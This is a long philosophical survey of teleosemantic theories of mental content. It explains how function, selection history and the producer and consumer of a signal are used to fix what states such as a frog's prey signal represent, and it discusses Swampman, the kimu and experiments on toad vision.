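Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, thinks functions explain what a whole system can do, and rejects the assumption behind all of these theories that a thing's function explains why it is there. For example, an assembly line can make a car because each worker or machine can do a simpler task and the tasks happen in a certain order. In general, a part *x* of a system *s* has the function of doing φ, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity to do ψ, if *x* can do φ in *s* and the analysis adequately explains the system's capacity partly by appeal to *x*'s ability to do φ in *s*.

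Cummins objects to explaining the presence of hearts by what hearts do, because he thinks what they do is causally irrelevant to their presence. He is right about what a heart does today, but Neander's definition concerns what earlier hearts did, and that affected which animals had descendants.

Causal-role functions depend on which capacity we want to explain. The heart's throbbing helps explain the overall noise of the circulatory system, so throbbing could, taking the definition literally, be a function of the heart. Cummins replies that such an analysis is of little interest because the capacities it cites are hardly simpler than the one they explain, though he admits this is a matter of degree.

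The more serious difficulty for teleosemantics is that Cummins requires a thing to be capable of performing its function. On his account, a heart that can't pump doesn't have the function of pumping, so it can't be failing at it. Some philosophers accept this and deny that biology needs a naturalistic notion of malfunction, but a theory of representation that relies on malfunction to explain error can't do the same. Still, both Cummins's notion and the selected-effect notion can be called "function". Millikan (2021) complains that writers continue to set her against Cummins, although she has long said that his functions are legitimate and often overlap with hers. The selected-effect theory depends on Cummins's functions, since the effects that selection favoured were once the causal roles of parts in living animals.

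In 1977, Boorse proposed a statistical alternative that defines a trait's function as its typical contribution, within a species, to survival and reproduction. A heart malfunctions, on this view, when it contributes much less than hearts typically do. The definition allows for individual malfunctions without referring to selection, but it has difficulty with widespread ones. If an epidemic damaged nearly everyone's pineal gland, secreting melatonin would stop being typical, and the damaged glands would no longer count as malfunctioning. A trait can also have a function that it rarely performs. Very few sperm ever fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. The selected-effect theory can explain this, because today's sperm exist because of the few that succeeded.

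The goal-contribution account, which Maley and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed in 2017, is close to Boorse's. *Rethinking Functions* (2024), which defends the account against the selected-effect theory, defines a function as a trait's regular contribution to an organism's biological goals, such as survival, development, reproduction and helping others. A damaged heart still has the function of pumping because hearts in the population regularly contribute to these goals by pumping. Maley and Piccinini allow the relevant population to extend into the past, which helps with the epidemic, because healthy glands from before it still count. This also makes function depend partly on history, though not on a history of selection. Piccinini has built a theory of content on this account.

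Bence Nanay defines function without referring to populations. He argues that historical theories have to sort traits into types, because on those theories a deformed heart gets its function from being the same type of trait as other hearts. He also argues that nobody can sort traits this way without already relying on functions. On his modal theory, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's inclusive fitness. A stopped heart still has the function of pumping because pumping would contribute to the animal's fitness.

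A trait could do many useful things that are not its function. Your earlobes would contribute to your fitness if they secreted an antidote to snake venom, but they don't have that function. Neander and Alex Rosenberg criticised Nanay's theory, and in his reply Nanay accepted that the truth of a claim about functions depends partly on what we are trying to explain. Fabian Hundertmark notes that this fits badly with teleosemantics. An interest in explaining something is a mental state with content, so teleosemantics would be explaining content in terms of content.

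### Swampman

The main reason for wanting a theory of function that doesn't depend on history is a thought experiment Donald Davidson published in 1987. By chance, particles in a swamp form an exact physical duplicate of Davidson, called Swampman. He greets Davidson's friends and talks about philosophy, and nobody notices a difference. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. On the selected-effect theory, nothing in his body has a function, so if content depends on such functions, he has no beliefs and his perceptions don't represent anything.

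The theory's defenders can still say that Swampman's brain has the same chemistry as Davidson's, and that each state has the same causes and effects inside his head. So he has Block's narrow meaning, if there is such a thing. But on their view, none of his states are true or false of the world. This is hard to accept partly because we would explain his behaviour as we explain Davidson's. When Swampman walks to the kitchen and pours a glass of water, it is natural to say that he correctly represented where the tap was.

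Millikan and Neander reply that Swampman has no such states, even though it is natural to think he does. In 1700 it was natural to think that there could be water without H₂O, but there couldn't, because water is H₂O. If having content consists in having a certain history, then a Swampman with beliefs is impossible in the same way, although Swampman himself is possible. Biology has other kinds defined by history, such as offspring. No matter how closely an animal resembles your daughter, it isn't your offspring unless it descends from you. Neander adds that outside thought experiments, anything as intricately organised as an eye results from a process of design, in which she includes natural selection. We are so used to inferring functions from such organisation that we do it even when the story rules them out.

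The comparison with water is incomplete, because the structure of H₂O explains how water behaves, while Swampman behaves like Davidson without sharing his history. Consciousness makes matters harder, because many philosophers believe that physical duplicates have the same conscious experiences. If so, Swampman has a sensation of red, and presumably it seems to him that something is red, which sounds like a state with content. Defenders of teleosemantics have to deny either that duplicates share their experiences or that experience brings content with it. Dretske denies the first, and Neander and Papineau deny the second.

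Papineau doesn't need to reject the intuition. He takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what representation is in the actual world, where states with content are states with a history of selection. Swampman doesn't exist, so the mere possibility of his having beliefs is no counterexample. Critics have replied that some real cases are enough like Swampman to cause trouble. Schulte objects that a reductive theory should tell us what having content consists in. If Swampman could have content without a history of selection, it is hard to see how content could consist in having one. This seems right, and it means that Papineau's reply protects only the weaker claim that content and selection occur together in our world.

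Shea's theory allows a compromise, because he counts learning, and even a past contribution to a system's own survival, among the processes that can give the system functions. Swampman therefore starts with no contents but begins to acquire them as he learns from what he does and keeps himself alive. The online essay *Teleosemantics & Swampman* similarly suggests that his thoughts have no meaning at first but gain it as his brain adjusts them to what he finds around him. This adjustment distinguishes him from a cloud of gas whose particles happen to spell "1+1=2" and drift apart a moment later.

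On this view, the counterintuitive period when Swampman represents nothing may be short, but his first successful walk to the kitchen still can't be due to correct representation. His states would also presumably gain content at different times, with those that guide his walking gaining it well before those he uses to discuss Kant.

### A dilemma for theories without history

If functions didn't depend on history, Swampman could have contents from the start. In *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, Hundertmark (2023) argues that the theories designed to allow this face a dilemma, because they all rely on dispositions. His main examples are Nanay's theory and one by Timothy Schroeder, in which functions come from regulation. A system regulates a part when it detects how far the part is from some goal state and acts to reduce the difference, as the body does with its temperature. For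 Schroeder, a neural state represents prey if the system regulates it so that it occurs when prey is there. The system that produces the state must therefore be disposed to change it when it doesn't match the facts. Nanay's theory requires a system that is disposed to raise the animal's fitness when the state carries the right information.

An object can keep a disposition even when something prevents it from showing. A sugar cube wrapped in cling film is still soluble, although it won't dissolve if you drop it in water. Other dispositions depend on an object's surroundings. A knight is not vulnerable in armour, but would be without it. Hundertmark accounts for both cases by defining an object as disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if anything that shared its relevant properties would do *M* in *C* under standard conditions. Anyone whose theory relies on dispositions then has to decide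 whether an animal's actual body and surroundings are among the relevant properties, like the armour, or whether standard conditions replace them, as they remove the cling film.

Suppose a state's function depends on the organism's current surroundings and bodily condition, so that its content can change when they do. In total darkness, or behind a blindfold, the visual system can't correct its states to match the scene, so on Schroeder's theory those states lose their contents. But people can have visual hallucinations in the dark. Nanay's theory has a similar result for an animal whose keepers shelter it completely and control its breeding. Nothing the animal does can affect its fitness, so the states that guide its movements represent nothing. Nanay uses these representations to distinguish actions from mere bodily movements, so he would have to say that the animal never acts.

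The alternative is to say that the blindfold only masks the disposition, as the cling film does, because a blindfold is not part of standard conditions. But standard conditions have to include many things, such as eyes that connect properly to the brain, muscles that move them, enough light, and no disease. Hundertmark thinks the most plausible reason to count this arrangement as standard is that everything in it works as designed, and that design in nature depends on past selection. The theory would then depend on history after all, and Swampman's states would again have no content.

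His argument for this second half of the dilemma is weaker than the rest. A defender might define standard conditions as whatever is usual for animals of that kind, without mentioning design. Hundertmark agrees that the best escape is to base functions on what types of item do, as Piccinini does, and not on the dispositions of a single brain. But such a theory needs a way to sort items into types, which is what Nanay objected to in historical theories. It also helps little with Swampman, who belongs to no species by descent. If he forms a population of one, whatever his heart and brain happen to do is typical of his kind.

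## Content from use: Millikan and Papineau

Having a function doesn't by itself make something a representation. A heart has the function of pumping blood and can fail at it, but a failing heart doesn't misrepresent anything. So a teleosemantic theory has to explain what kind of function representations have, and how that function determines their content. Millikan and Papineau both look at how the rest of the system uses a state. Very roughly, they hold that a state represents whatever must be true for the behaviour it prompts to succeed.

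### Producers and consumers

On Millikan's theory, every representation passes from a producer to one or more consumers, and natural selection or learning must have shaped the two sides to work together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a beaver that notices danger and slaps the water with its tail, which makes nearby beavers dive for cover. The beaver that slaps is the producer, and the beavers that dive are the consumers. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal, such as its visual system and the mechanisms that move its limbs.

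Stegmann (2009) argues in *A Consumer‐Based Teleosemantics for Animal Signals* that many animal signals lack the cooperation Millikan requires, although the biologists who study them routinely assign them contents.

A splash's meaning depends on the condition that made diving useful to beavers in the past. Diving wastes energy when there is no danger. It helped the ancestors of today's beavers when danger was nearby, which explains why beavers still dive when they hear a splash. Danger is therefore what Millikan calls a Normal condition for the success of the splash's consumers, the beavers that hear it. A Normal condition, with a capital N, need not be usual. It only has to have held on the past occasions when the mechanism did what led to its survival.

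The time and place of each splash are also part of the signal. A splash at place *l* and time *t* corresponds to danger at *l* and *t*, so changing the time of the splash changes the time of the danger it represents. Even this simple signal thus belongs to a large family, and one mapping rule gives the content of every member. We find the rule by looking at the occasions when past consumers performed their functions in the Normal way, and asking which correspondence between signals and the world helps to explain their success.

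The honeybee's dance has a richer rule. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and other bees then fly off to look for it. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, uses a simplified version in which a dance at some angle to the vertical corresponds to nectar at the same angle to the sun, and *n* waggles correspond to a distance of 300/*n* metres. (Real bees waggle for longer when the nectar is further away.) A dance of 3 waggles at 84 degrees therefore represents nectar 100 metres away, 84 degrees from the direction of the sun. Even if no bee has ever performed this dance before, it has a content because, like the octopus's new skin pattern, it gets a derived function from the mechanism that produced it.

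Millikan has described the isomorphism between signals and the world as the basic representing relation, with functions needed only to account for error. But many isomorphisms pair the same dances with the same distances. Shea compares two of them:

| Waggles | Regular rule | Scrambled rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

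If bees had always flown 60 metres after seeing three waggles, and the dancers had danced accordingly, three waggles would mean 60 metres. Shea concludes that the history of use selects the mapping, and that the mere existence of an isomorphism explains nothing. This seems right, and it answers the objection to Millikan that correspondences are too easy to find to determine content. A regular rule still has the advantage of extending to new cases, since it gives 50 metres for six waggles, for which the scrambled list has no entry.

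### The frog

Much of the debate about these theories concerns a frog that snaps its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Many of these are insects, but a healthy frog also snaps at specks of dirt. The frog's visual system is the producer, some signal in its nervous system is the candidate representation, and the mechanism that aims and fires the tongue is the consumer.

To work out the signal's content on Millikan's theory, we start with what the tongue mechanism is for. Frogs have it because it supplied their ancestors with food. We then ask what had to correspond to the signal on the occasions when it did so. The answer is food. Being small, dark and moving was not enough, since a speck of dirt with those properties fed nobody. An image on the retina didn't feed the frog either, so the theory also avoids the earlier difficulty about all the intermediate causes of a perception. Millikan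 concludes that the signal means that there is frog food at that place and time. When the frog snaps at dirt, its signal is false, even though every part of the frog is working as it should. (Neander, who starts from what causes the signal, thinks it represents something small, dark and moving.)

Most of a frog's signals could be false without affecting this result. Suppose a frog snaps 100 times and catches prey 30 times. Each catch provides 10 units of energy and each snap uses 1. The frog gains 30 × 10 − 100 = 200 units, although 70 of its 100 signals were false. In general, if a fraction *p* of snaps succeed, a catch provides *b* units and a snap uses *c*, the frog gains energy whenever *pb* > *c*. In this example, more than one snap in ten must succeed.

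Selection can even favour the less accurate of two frogs. A fussier frog that snapped only 25 times and caught 20 insects would be right 80 percent of the time, but would gain only 20 × 10 − 25 = 175 units. The content is still *food* for both frogs, because only the catches explain why the mechanism survived. Millikan's example is the eyeblink reflex, which may go off uselessly many times for each time it keeps something out of the eye.

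### Contents that are too detailed

A frog needed oxygen and gravity, as well as food, to benefit from a snap. If every such condition counted toward the signal's content, the signal would mean partly that gravity had about its usual strength. Some defenders of Millikan reply that the content includes only conditions specific to the signal, which excludes gravity because it is there whether or not the signal occurs.

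This reply does not help with conditions that, unlike gravity, are present only some of the time. A fly does the frog no good if it carries a dangerous disease or if a crow is standing nearby. Neander argued in 1995 that, on Millikan's theory, the signal should therefore mean something like *food that is not infected, with no crow around*.

Millikan answers that the signal could have such detailed content only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that matched such detailed conditions. It could have that function only if something reaching the frog's eye carried the information that the fly was healthy and that no crow was near, and nothing does. Millikan rejects many readers' interpretation of her theory as saying that the consumer alone determines content, and her later work gives the producer a larger part.

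This reply may prove too much, because the light that reaches the frog's eye doesn't distinguish food from dirt either. Millikan can say that a small, dark, moving image still carries information about food because it makes food more likely, but it also makes healthy food more likely. If 28 of the 30 insects in the example were healthy, the image would raise the probability of a healthy insect almost as much as the probability of an insect. She needs a notion of information on which the image carries information about food but not about healthy food, and Scarantino's weak definition does not supply one.

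### Describing and directing

Signals can also direct behaviour. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the same list of groceries could be a shopping list or an inventory of what somebody has bought. If the list and the bag don't match, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list, and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls representations that work like the shopping list directive and those that work like the inventory descriptive.

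A directive representation has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about what it represents. Desires are the main example. A thing can have a function that it rarely or never performs, so desires can have this function even though most may go unsatisfied and nothing could satisfy the desire to square the circle. A descriptive representation represents a condition that must hold if the consumer's response is to achieve its purpose in the Normal way. A woman's belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps her stay dry in the way beliefs are supposed to help only if the umbrella is there.

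Some representations both describe and direct. When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks running. The call describes where food is, because it benefits the chicks only if there is food where she is. It also directs the chicks, because its function is to make them come and eat. Millikan calls such signals pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. The bee dance is another example, since it represents both where the nectar is and where to go.

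A pushmi-pullyu representation differs from a belief joined to a desire because it can guide action without inference. A chick, for example, runs as a direct response to the call. An animal with separate beliefs and desires must combine them to infer what to do, because descriptive information is useless without a goal, and the animal can't pursue a goal without some information about how to reach it. Millikan therefore expects that beliefs and desires evolved later than pushmi-pullyu representations, as more specialised tools.

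She suspects that people still use the older kind. Your intention to spend Tuesday in town, for example, helps to get you there, and you also rely on it as a fact about the future when you plan the rest of your week. It would be wasteful for the brain to store the same thing twice. Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, extends the category to the lists of numbers that language software uses to encode words.

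### Papineau's desire-first theory

Papineau's original theory applies to creatures that have separate beliefs and desires. A desire's content is the effect that led a selection process to favour it. The process can be natural selection, as when ancestors who wanted food ate more and left more offspring, or learning from rewards. A belief's content is, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires behind them. If you want food and a certain belief leads you to go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge, because that would make the trip succeed.

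The account of belief comes from a similar one that the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed in 1927. Such theories, called success semantics, explain the contents of beliefs by the satisfaction of desires, without mentioning biological functions. Someone who wants a naturalistic theory still has to explain what makes a desire a desire for food, and Papineau uses selection to do this.

Critics object that some desires have no suitable history. For example, John wants to bury his broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree, but selection has never favoured that desire for getting the phone buried. Other desires, such as the desire for sunny weather, can't help bring about their own satisfaction. Beliefs raise the same problem. Roloff describes the common complaint that teleosemantics can't account for contents that played no part in our evolution.

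One reply is that new thoughts have familiar parts. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau (2016) doubts that anyone had thought "old tables make good toothpicks" before he wrote it down, but people already had the concepts. On this view, concepts get their contents from their roles in basic beliefs and desires, and we can then recombine them freely. The concept of a table can't owe its content to genes, but it might owe it to learning, a possibility Garson and Papineau discuss in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents*. For Millikan, even a desire to climb Mount Everest backwards has a derived function, which it gets from the mechanisms that form desires.

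These replies make novel thoughts much less mysterious, but the reply that appeals to familiar parts is incomplete. It needs a way to derive the content of *table* from the contents of whole beliefs and desires, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the solution won't be fully convincing until someone works it out in detail.

A desire also has too many useful effects. The desire for food leads to eating, then to the absorption of nutrients, and eventually to offspring. To choose between these, Papineau borrows Neander's idea of a specific function, the most immediate effect a component is supposed to have when we analyse the system into parts. The heart's specific function is to pump. If it pumps but no oxygen circulates, the fault may lie with the lungs. Similarly, a desire for water has performed its specific function once water enters the body, even if the stomach then fails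 to absorb it. This excludes effects that come too late, but it may not exclude those that come too early, such as reaching for the glass.

### Many beliefs, luck and useful errors

People rarely act on a single belief. Someone who goes to the fridge for food also has beliefs about where the fridge is and whether she can open it. If any of these is false, the trip may fail even though there is food in the fridge. Papineau therefore applies his formula to whole sets of beliefs and finds the content of each belief by comparing the sets that contain it. For example, someone might act on the same belief by going to the kitchen when she thinks the fridge is there, and to the garage after she has moved it. The two trips require the fridge to be in different places, but both require food in it, so the content of the shared belief is that there is food in the fridge.

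Even if all her beliefs are true, they don't guarantee success, because the trip also depends on gravity and oxygen, about which she may have no beliefs. This resembles the problem of background conditions for Millikan, but it is worse for Papineau because he asks what would *guarantee* success. Others have suggested ways to amend the formula, but it is unclear which, if any, is correct.

A false belief can also lead to success. In one of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up, and happens to find a pool on the way. The monkey satisfies its thirst, but its belief has not performed its function of matching the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream. Papineau compares this to a case where an insect's camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares off a bird, so that the camouflage saves the insect without hiding it.

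Beliefs that are useful *because* they are false are a harder case. Suppose most people overestimate their social standing, and selection has favoured this because it makes them more enterprising. The belief then seems to serve its purpose when it is false. Papineau replies that it has two functions, to keep up morale and to guide action towards whatever the person wants. Someone who enters a popularity contest to win $100 needs her belief about her popularity to be true. Papineau takes only the guiding function to determine content. This is reasonable, since all beliefs share that function, but it means that we can't determine a state's content from its functions alone, because we also have to know which of them is the representational one.

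### The producer-consumer version

In an earlier paper, Papineau called it a moot point whether we should speak of representation in systems that lack the relevant features of beliefs and desires. By 2016 he had adopted a more general theory that includes the desire-first account as a special case. Suppose a consumer whose specific function is to achieve some end *E* responds to a state *R* with behaviour *B*. Then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* leads to *E*. When the consumer is a desire for water, *E* is getting water and *C* is whatever makes the chosen action a way to get it.

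The consumer may also be another perceptual mechanism. One part of the visual system might detect edges, and a later part might use its output to build representations of whole objects. The earlier part's states represent edges because the later part uses them in a way that works only if edges are present.

Frogs probably have no desires in Papineau's sense, because separate visual pathways control their feeding and their avoidance of obstacles, with no central system that weighs goals. He therefore applies the idea of a specific function to the prey-catching system. If the frog catches an insect but can't digest it, the catching system has still done its job. Papineau concludes that the signal represents a flying insect rather than, say, a source of nutrients, though he once thought there was no fact of the matter. Bergman argues in *Living with semantic indeterminacy* that teleosemantics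 can accept some indeterminacy of this kind, as we accept that some words are vague. Papineau's argument identifies catching as the relevant stage, since it comes before digestion, but it doesn't obviously settle how to describe what the frog catches, because the insects its ancestors caught were also food.

Papineau admits that someone could keep this structure and drop the history of selection. He compares this to insisting that a watch need not have had a designer. He thinks this would gain nothing, because every actual watch had one, and we can't work out how a watch runs without asking what its maker wanted the parts to do. This makes history a valuable guide to functions, but it doesn't answer Schulte's objection about what it is to have content.

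### The kimu

In 1992, Paul Pietroski devised the best-known counterexample to theories of this kind. The kimu are colour-blind creatures whose only predators, the snorf, hunt in the valley at dawn. A mutation gives one kimu a brain state that occurs in response to red things, along with a liking for them. Every morning it climbs the nearest hill to enjoy the red sunrise, and so avoids the snorf. Its descendants inherit the trait, which spreads only because it keeps them away from the snorf.

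On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state means something like *no snorf this way* rather than *red*, because being away from snorf helped the kimu survive and seeing red did not. Pietroski finds this incredible, because the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if you planted a red flag among them. A kimu alive today might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

Millikan accepts the conclusion. She argues that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. Otherwise no animal could represent food as food, because an eye cannot detect that something is nutritious. Carolyn Price adds that wanting to avoid snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to see red. But people climb hills for the view, so wanting to see red seems a good enough reason. Price's argument also assumes that we assign contents to make behaviour look rational. Vision scientists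 usually aim instead to explain how an animal picks out objects by their visible features, and *red* is more useful for that purpose.

Papineau's reply is more persuasive. He thinks Pietroski's story leads us to imagine a creature with general-purpose vision, which might use the same state to find apples or avoid blood. The state would then guide many kinds of behaviour, and the condition that made them all succeed might well be the presence of something red. But if the state only ever moves the kimu away from predators, the content *no snorf this way* is less strange. This reply explains why our intuitions differ from Millikan's verdict without simply dismissing them. It also implies that a state's content can change when new consumers begin to use it, even if its causes stay the same.

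### Consumers inside a brain

When a beaver slaps its tail and others dive, it is easy to tell the sender of the signal from the receivers. In a brain, almost every neuron both receives and sends signals. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith worries that any neuron's firing could count as a signal, as receiving one, or as sending another, depending on how we divide up the network. If that division were arbitrary, contents that depend on a state's consumer would be arbitrary too.

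In *Teleosemantic Modeling of Cognitive Representations*, Artiga thinks this worry is exaggerated, because neuroscientists already investigate which brain areas signal to which. On one hypothesis about face recognition, an area in the occipital lobe does early processing and passes the results to an area in the fusiform gyrus. On a rival hypothesis, the fusiform area first makes a rough classification and the occipital area then adds detail. Some patients with damage to the occipital area can still tell that they are looking at a face, which counts against the first hypothesis.

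Evidence of this kind can establish which area uses another's output, but to apply a teleosemantic theory we also need to know what each area's use is for. Artiga finds it more troubling that one brain state may have many consumers, that some states have no direct link to perception or behaviour, and that signals often travel in loops, so that two areas consume each other's output. He thinks the basic theory doesn't yet cover such cases, and proposes to extend it with mathematical models of how signalling evolves. Papineau's edge detectors show how a state could get its content from a consumer that only produces further representations. But the content of the edge signal then depends on the function of the object-building mechanism, and that function depends on whatever uses the mechanism's output. If the signals run in a loop, we can't assign contents one at a time by working back from behaviour.

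## Content from normal causes: Dretske and Neander

Millikan and Papineau look for a state's content in how the rest of the system uses it, while Dretske and Neander look at what causes the state when the system works properly. Their approach is closer to what many neuroscientists do when they show an animal a stimulus and record which cells fire. But every state has many causes, which is a problem for the crude causal theory, so Dretske and Neander use functions to choose among them.

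### The function of indicating

On Dretske's strict definition of information, a state can't indicate something that isn't so. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" doesn't indicate how much petrol is in the tank, but indicating this is still its function. In the 1980s Dretske therefore proposed that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. The stuck gauge misrepresents the tank because it fails to perform its function.

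The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a simple natural example of error that Dretske considered. Some ocean bacteria can't survive where there is much oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them, called magnetosomes, line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that follows it ends up in the sediment on the sea floor, where there is almost no oxygen. If somebody holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacterium swims upwards and dies.

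Whether the magnetosomes misled the bacterium, as they seem to have done, depends on their function. They indicated the wrong direction if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but they worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the magnetic field around them. The bacterium's ancestors survived because their magnetosomes led them away from oxygen by lining up with the local field. Selection favoured both, so the bacterium's history doesn't settle which function the magnetosomes have, and Dretske concluded that this was not a clear case of error.

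Perception raises the same problem, so we can't avoid it just by denying that bacteria represent anything. When you see a chair across the room, your visual state indicates the chair by indicating a pattern of light. You represent the chair, since otherwise you would not try to walk over and sit on it. A theory has to explain why your visual state represents the chair rather than the light.

Giving the bacterium a second sense wouldn't settle what its internal state represents. Suppose it could also find the depths by detecting dim light. Its state would then indicate *a downward field or dim light*, and each further sense would add another "or". Dretske's solution was to require learning. If an animal can learn any number of new signs of food, no fixed list of smells, sounds and colours covers everything its state might come to respond to. The signs can change, but they all indicate food,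 so the state represents food.

Philosophers disagree about whether this works. A critic could say that the animal's state represents the list of signs the animal has learned so far, and changes its content whenever the animal learns another. The requirement also seems to rule out determinate content, and therefore error, in innate perceptual systems. By 1988 Dretske seems to have dropped it as a general condition, although he still held that only learning gives a state the kind of content that explains behaviour. That left him without an explanation of how an innate visual system could represent chairs and not just light.

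Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but that parts of the failure point towards a better theory. One difficulty is that, in Dretske's sense, a signal indicates something only if it guarantees it. A frog's signal has never guaranteed that an insect is present, so it is hard to see how selection could have favoured the signal for indicating insects.

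### Neander's response functions

Neander stated her theory most fully in her 2017 book, *A Mark of the Mental*. The theory covers only the states involved in sensing and perceiving, and it defines information as causation, so an event carries information about its causes. This makes it puzzling how a state could have the function of being caused by an insect, because a function is an effect that selection favoured, and being caused by something is not an effect.

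Neander answers that the function belongs to the system that produces the state. A system can have what she calls a response function, the function of responding to one thing by doing another. Martínez, in a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, reports her example of melatonin, which makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better producing melatonin when the light dims than at random, so selection can favour producing it in response to dim light.

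On her theory, a sensory state *R* represents *C*, and not some nearer cause *N*, if:

1. selection favoured the system for producing *R* in response to *C*, and
2. if selection also favoured it for producing *R* in response to *N*, this was because responding to *N* was a means of responding to *C*, and not the other way round.

A frog's visual system responds to things that are small, dark and moving. Selection favoured this response because such things were often nutritious. But it can't have favoured a response to nutritional value, because no frog's visual system has ever been sensitive to that. Under Clause 1, the content is therefore *something small, dark and moving*, not *frog food*. The clause also excludes *uninfected food*, which was a problem for Millikan, and implies that Pietroski's kimu represent red.

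Light from the insect and activity in the frog's retina also help cause the signal. Clause 2 excludes them because the frog responds to the moving thing by responding to the light, but not the other way around.

If we treat magnetosomes as a sensory system, the two clauses surprisingly imply that their alignment represents the Earth's field rather than a lack of oxygen. A lack of oxygen doesn't cause magnetosomes to line up, so clause 1 excludes it. The Earth's field does, by way of the field immediately around the bacterium, so clause 2 favours the Earth's field over the local one. The bar magnet would then cause an error about the direction of the Earth's field, but not about oxygen.

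Neander uses clause 2 only to choose between candidates that have already passed clause 1. This prevents clause 2 from leading back to *frog food*, as it might otherwise seem to do, since the frog responds to small, dark, moving things as a means of getting food. Carolyn Price and Artiga question whether clause 2 fits the idea behind clause 1. Schulte thinks it does, but that it assigns the wrong contents in some cases, probably including smell, and he has developed a modified version.

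Martínez raises a more basic worry. Neander's contents can be only as definite as the facts about what causes what, and we describe causes differently in different contexts. It can be perfectly reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. We might try to be more exact by asking what the firing of a cell carries most information about, in the mathematical sense. But if a bug *X* affects the firing *Z* only by way of the light *Y*, then

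*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

where *I* measures how much one thing tells us about another. The firing therefore carries at least as much information about the light as about the bug. This doesn't refute Neander, who does not use this measure, but it means that she can't use it to explain why the content is the bug's appearance.

Martínez also points out that Millikan had already described response functions in 1984, under another name. Her example was a chameleon whose skin changes to match what it sits on. So Neander and Millikan agree about which functions exist but disagree about which of them determine content.

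Some representations don't fit a causal theory easily. Todd Ganson argues that we perceive distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't causally connected to it. Thoughts about tomorrow are also hard to fit, because tomorrow doesn't cause them. This second case doesn't count against a theory of perception such as Neander's, but it shows that she would have to add a lot to explain thought.

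### What frogs and toads respond to

Neander supports her verdict with experiments on vision. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues at MIT recorded from single fibres in the optic nerves of frogs. The University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition* describes how they placed an aluminium dome around the frog's eye and used magnets to move small dark objects inside it. Some fibres, which they called convexity detectors, responded to curved edges on objects darker than the background. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Inf1 CG, VMA lecture 3*, these fibres responded most when the object moved intermittently. NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes* quote the team's observation that a frog will starve while surrounded by food that doesn't move, and that any small moving object can fool it.

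Neander relies mainly on later work by Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues on toads, which catch prey in much the same way. Ewert's group moved simple shapes past toads and varied the shapes' length along and across the direction of movement. The toads preferred a stripe that moved lengthways, like a worm, to one that moved broadside on.

Some cells in the optic tectum, a midbrain area that contains maps of the visual field, respond in a pattern that matches this preference. No cells in the retina do. Tectal cells called T5.1 fire more as a shape gets longer in the direction of movement. TH3 cells, just in front of the tectum, help the toad distinguish shapes that extend across their path. Collier (2018), in *Seeing Past Causes*, explains that a third group, T5.2, receives excitation from T5.1 and inhibition from TH3. T5.2 cells therefore fire at worm-like shapes and fire less as a shape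 gets longer across its path. Their firing leads the toad to turn towards the shape.

When the researchers cut the connection between the TH3 area and the tectum, the tectal cells lost this inhibition and responded much more freely. Frogs with damage in this region will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs. When the damage makes the signal fire at a hand, the signal is wrong, even if it means only *something small, dark and moving*. This answers an early objection to Neander, that a signal with that content could never be wrong.

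Neander concludes that a T5.2 cell's firing represents something worm-like moving at a particular place, a more exact version of what she says about the frog. One of her reasons, according to the review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, is that later processing must be able to extract a visual state's content from what reaches the retina. The red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* tastes bad to toads, but it makes their T5.2 cells fire and they try to catch it. The circuit doesn't distinguish it from an edible worm, so saying that the cells represent prey doesn't help explain how the circuit works.

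She also argues against Dretske's suggestion that a state represents whatever its occurrence makes most probable. Each T5.2 cell responds to one part of the visual field. But when the cell fires, it is always at least as probable that something is on the toad's left as that something is at one particular spot on its left. Dretske's rule would therefore favour a vaguer location than the one the toad aims at.

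Collier accepts the evidence but thinks the firing represents both something worm-like and prey. He replaces Neander's causal relation with a probabilistic one, so that a state represents whatever it has the function of varying with. In his view, *worm-like* explains how the toad's brain processes the image, and *prey* explains why snapping is appropriate. *How Frogs See the World* also uses explanations of behaviour as the test, but argues that the best scientific explanations of what frogs do require the content to include being small, dark and moving, and to leave out being frog food. This disagreement is about what we want contents to explain, so the cell recordings can't resolve it.

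Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks that Neander has won the argument with other teleosemanticists about the toad, but that this doesn't support teleosemantics. To explain how a toad recognises prey, scientists need to know what T5.2 cells respond to and what their firing causes. They can learn both by studying living toads, without asking what selection favoured.

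Neander replies that scientists learn how normal vision works partly by studying damaged brains, and "damaged" implies a standard of proper functioning. Egan thinks this standard can come from the mathematical function that a system computes. If a device's states stand for numbers and it normally adds them, it has made a mistake when it gets 99 from 57 and 43, whatever its history. Egan is right that the experiments don't depend on history. But she assumes that the device is an adder. Kripke's puzzle about addition showed that this is hard to justify from the device's behaviour alone, since its behaviour includes the mistakes.

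### Three problems of indeterminacy

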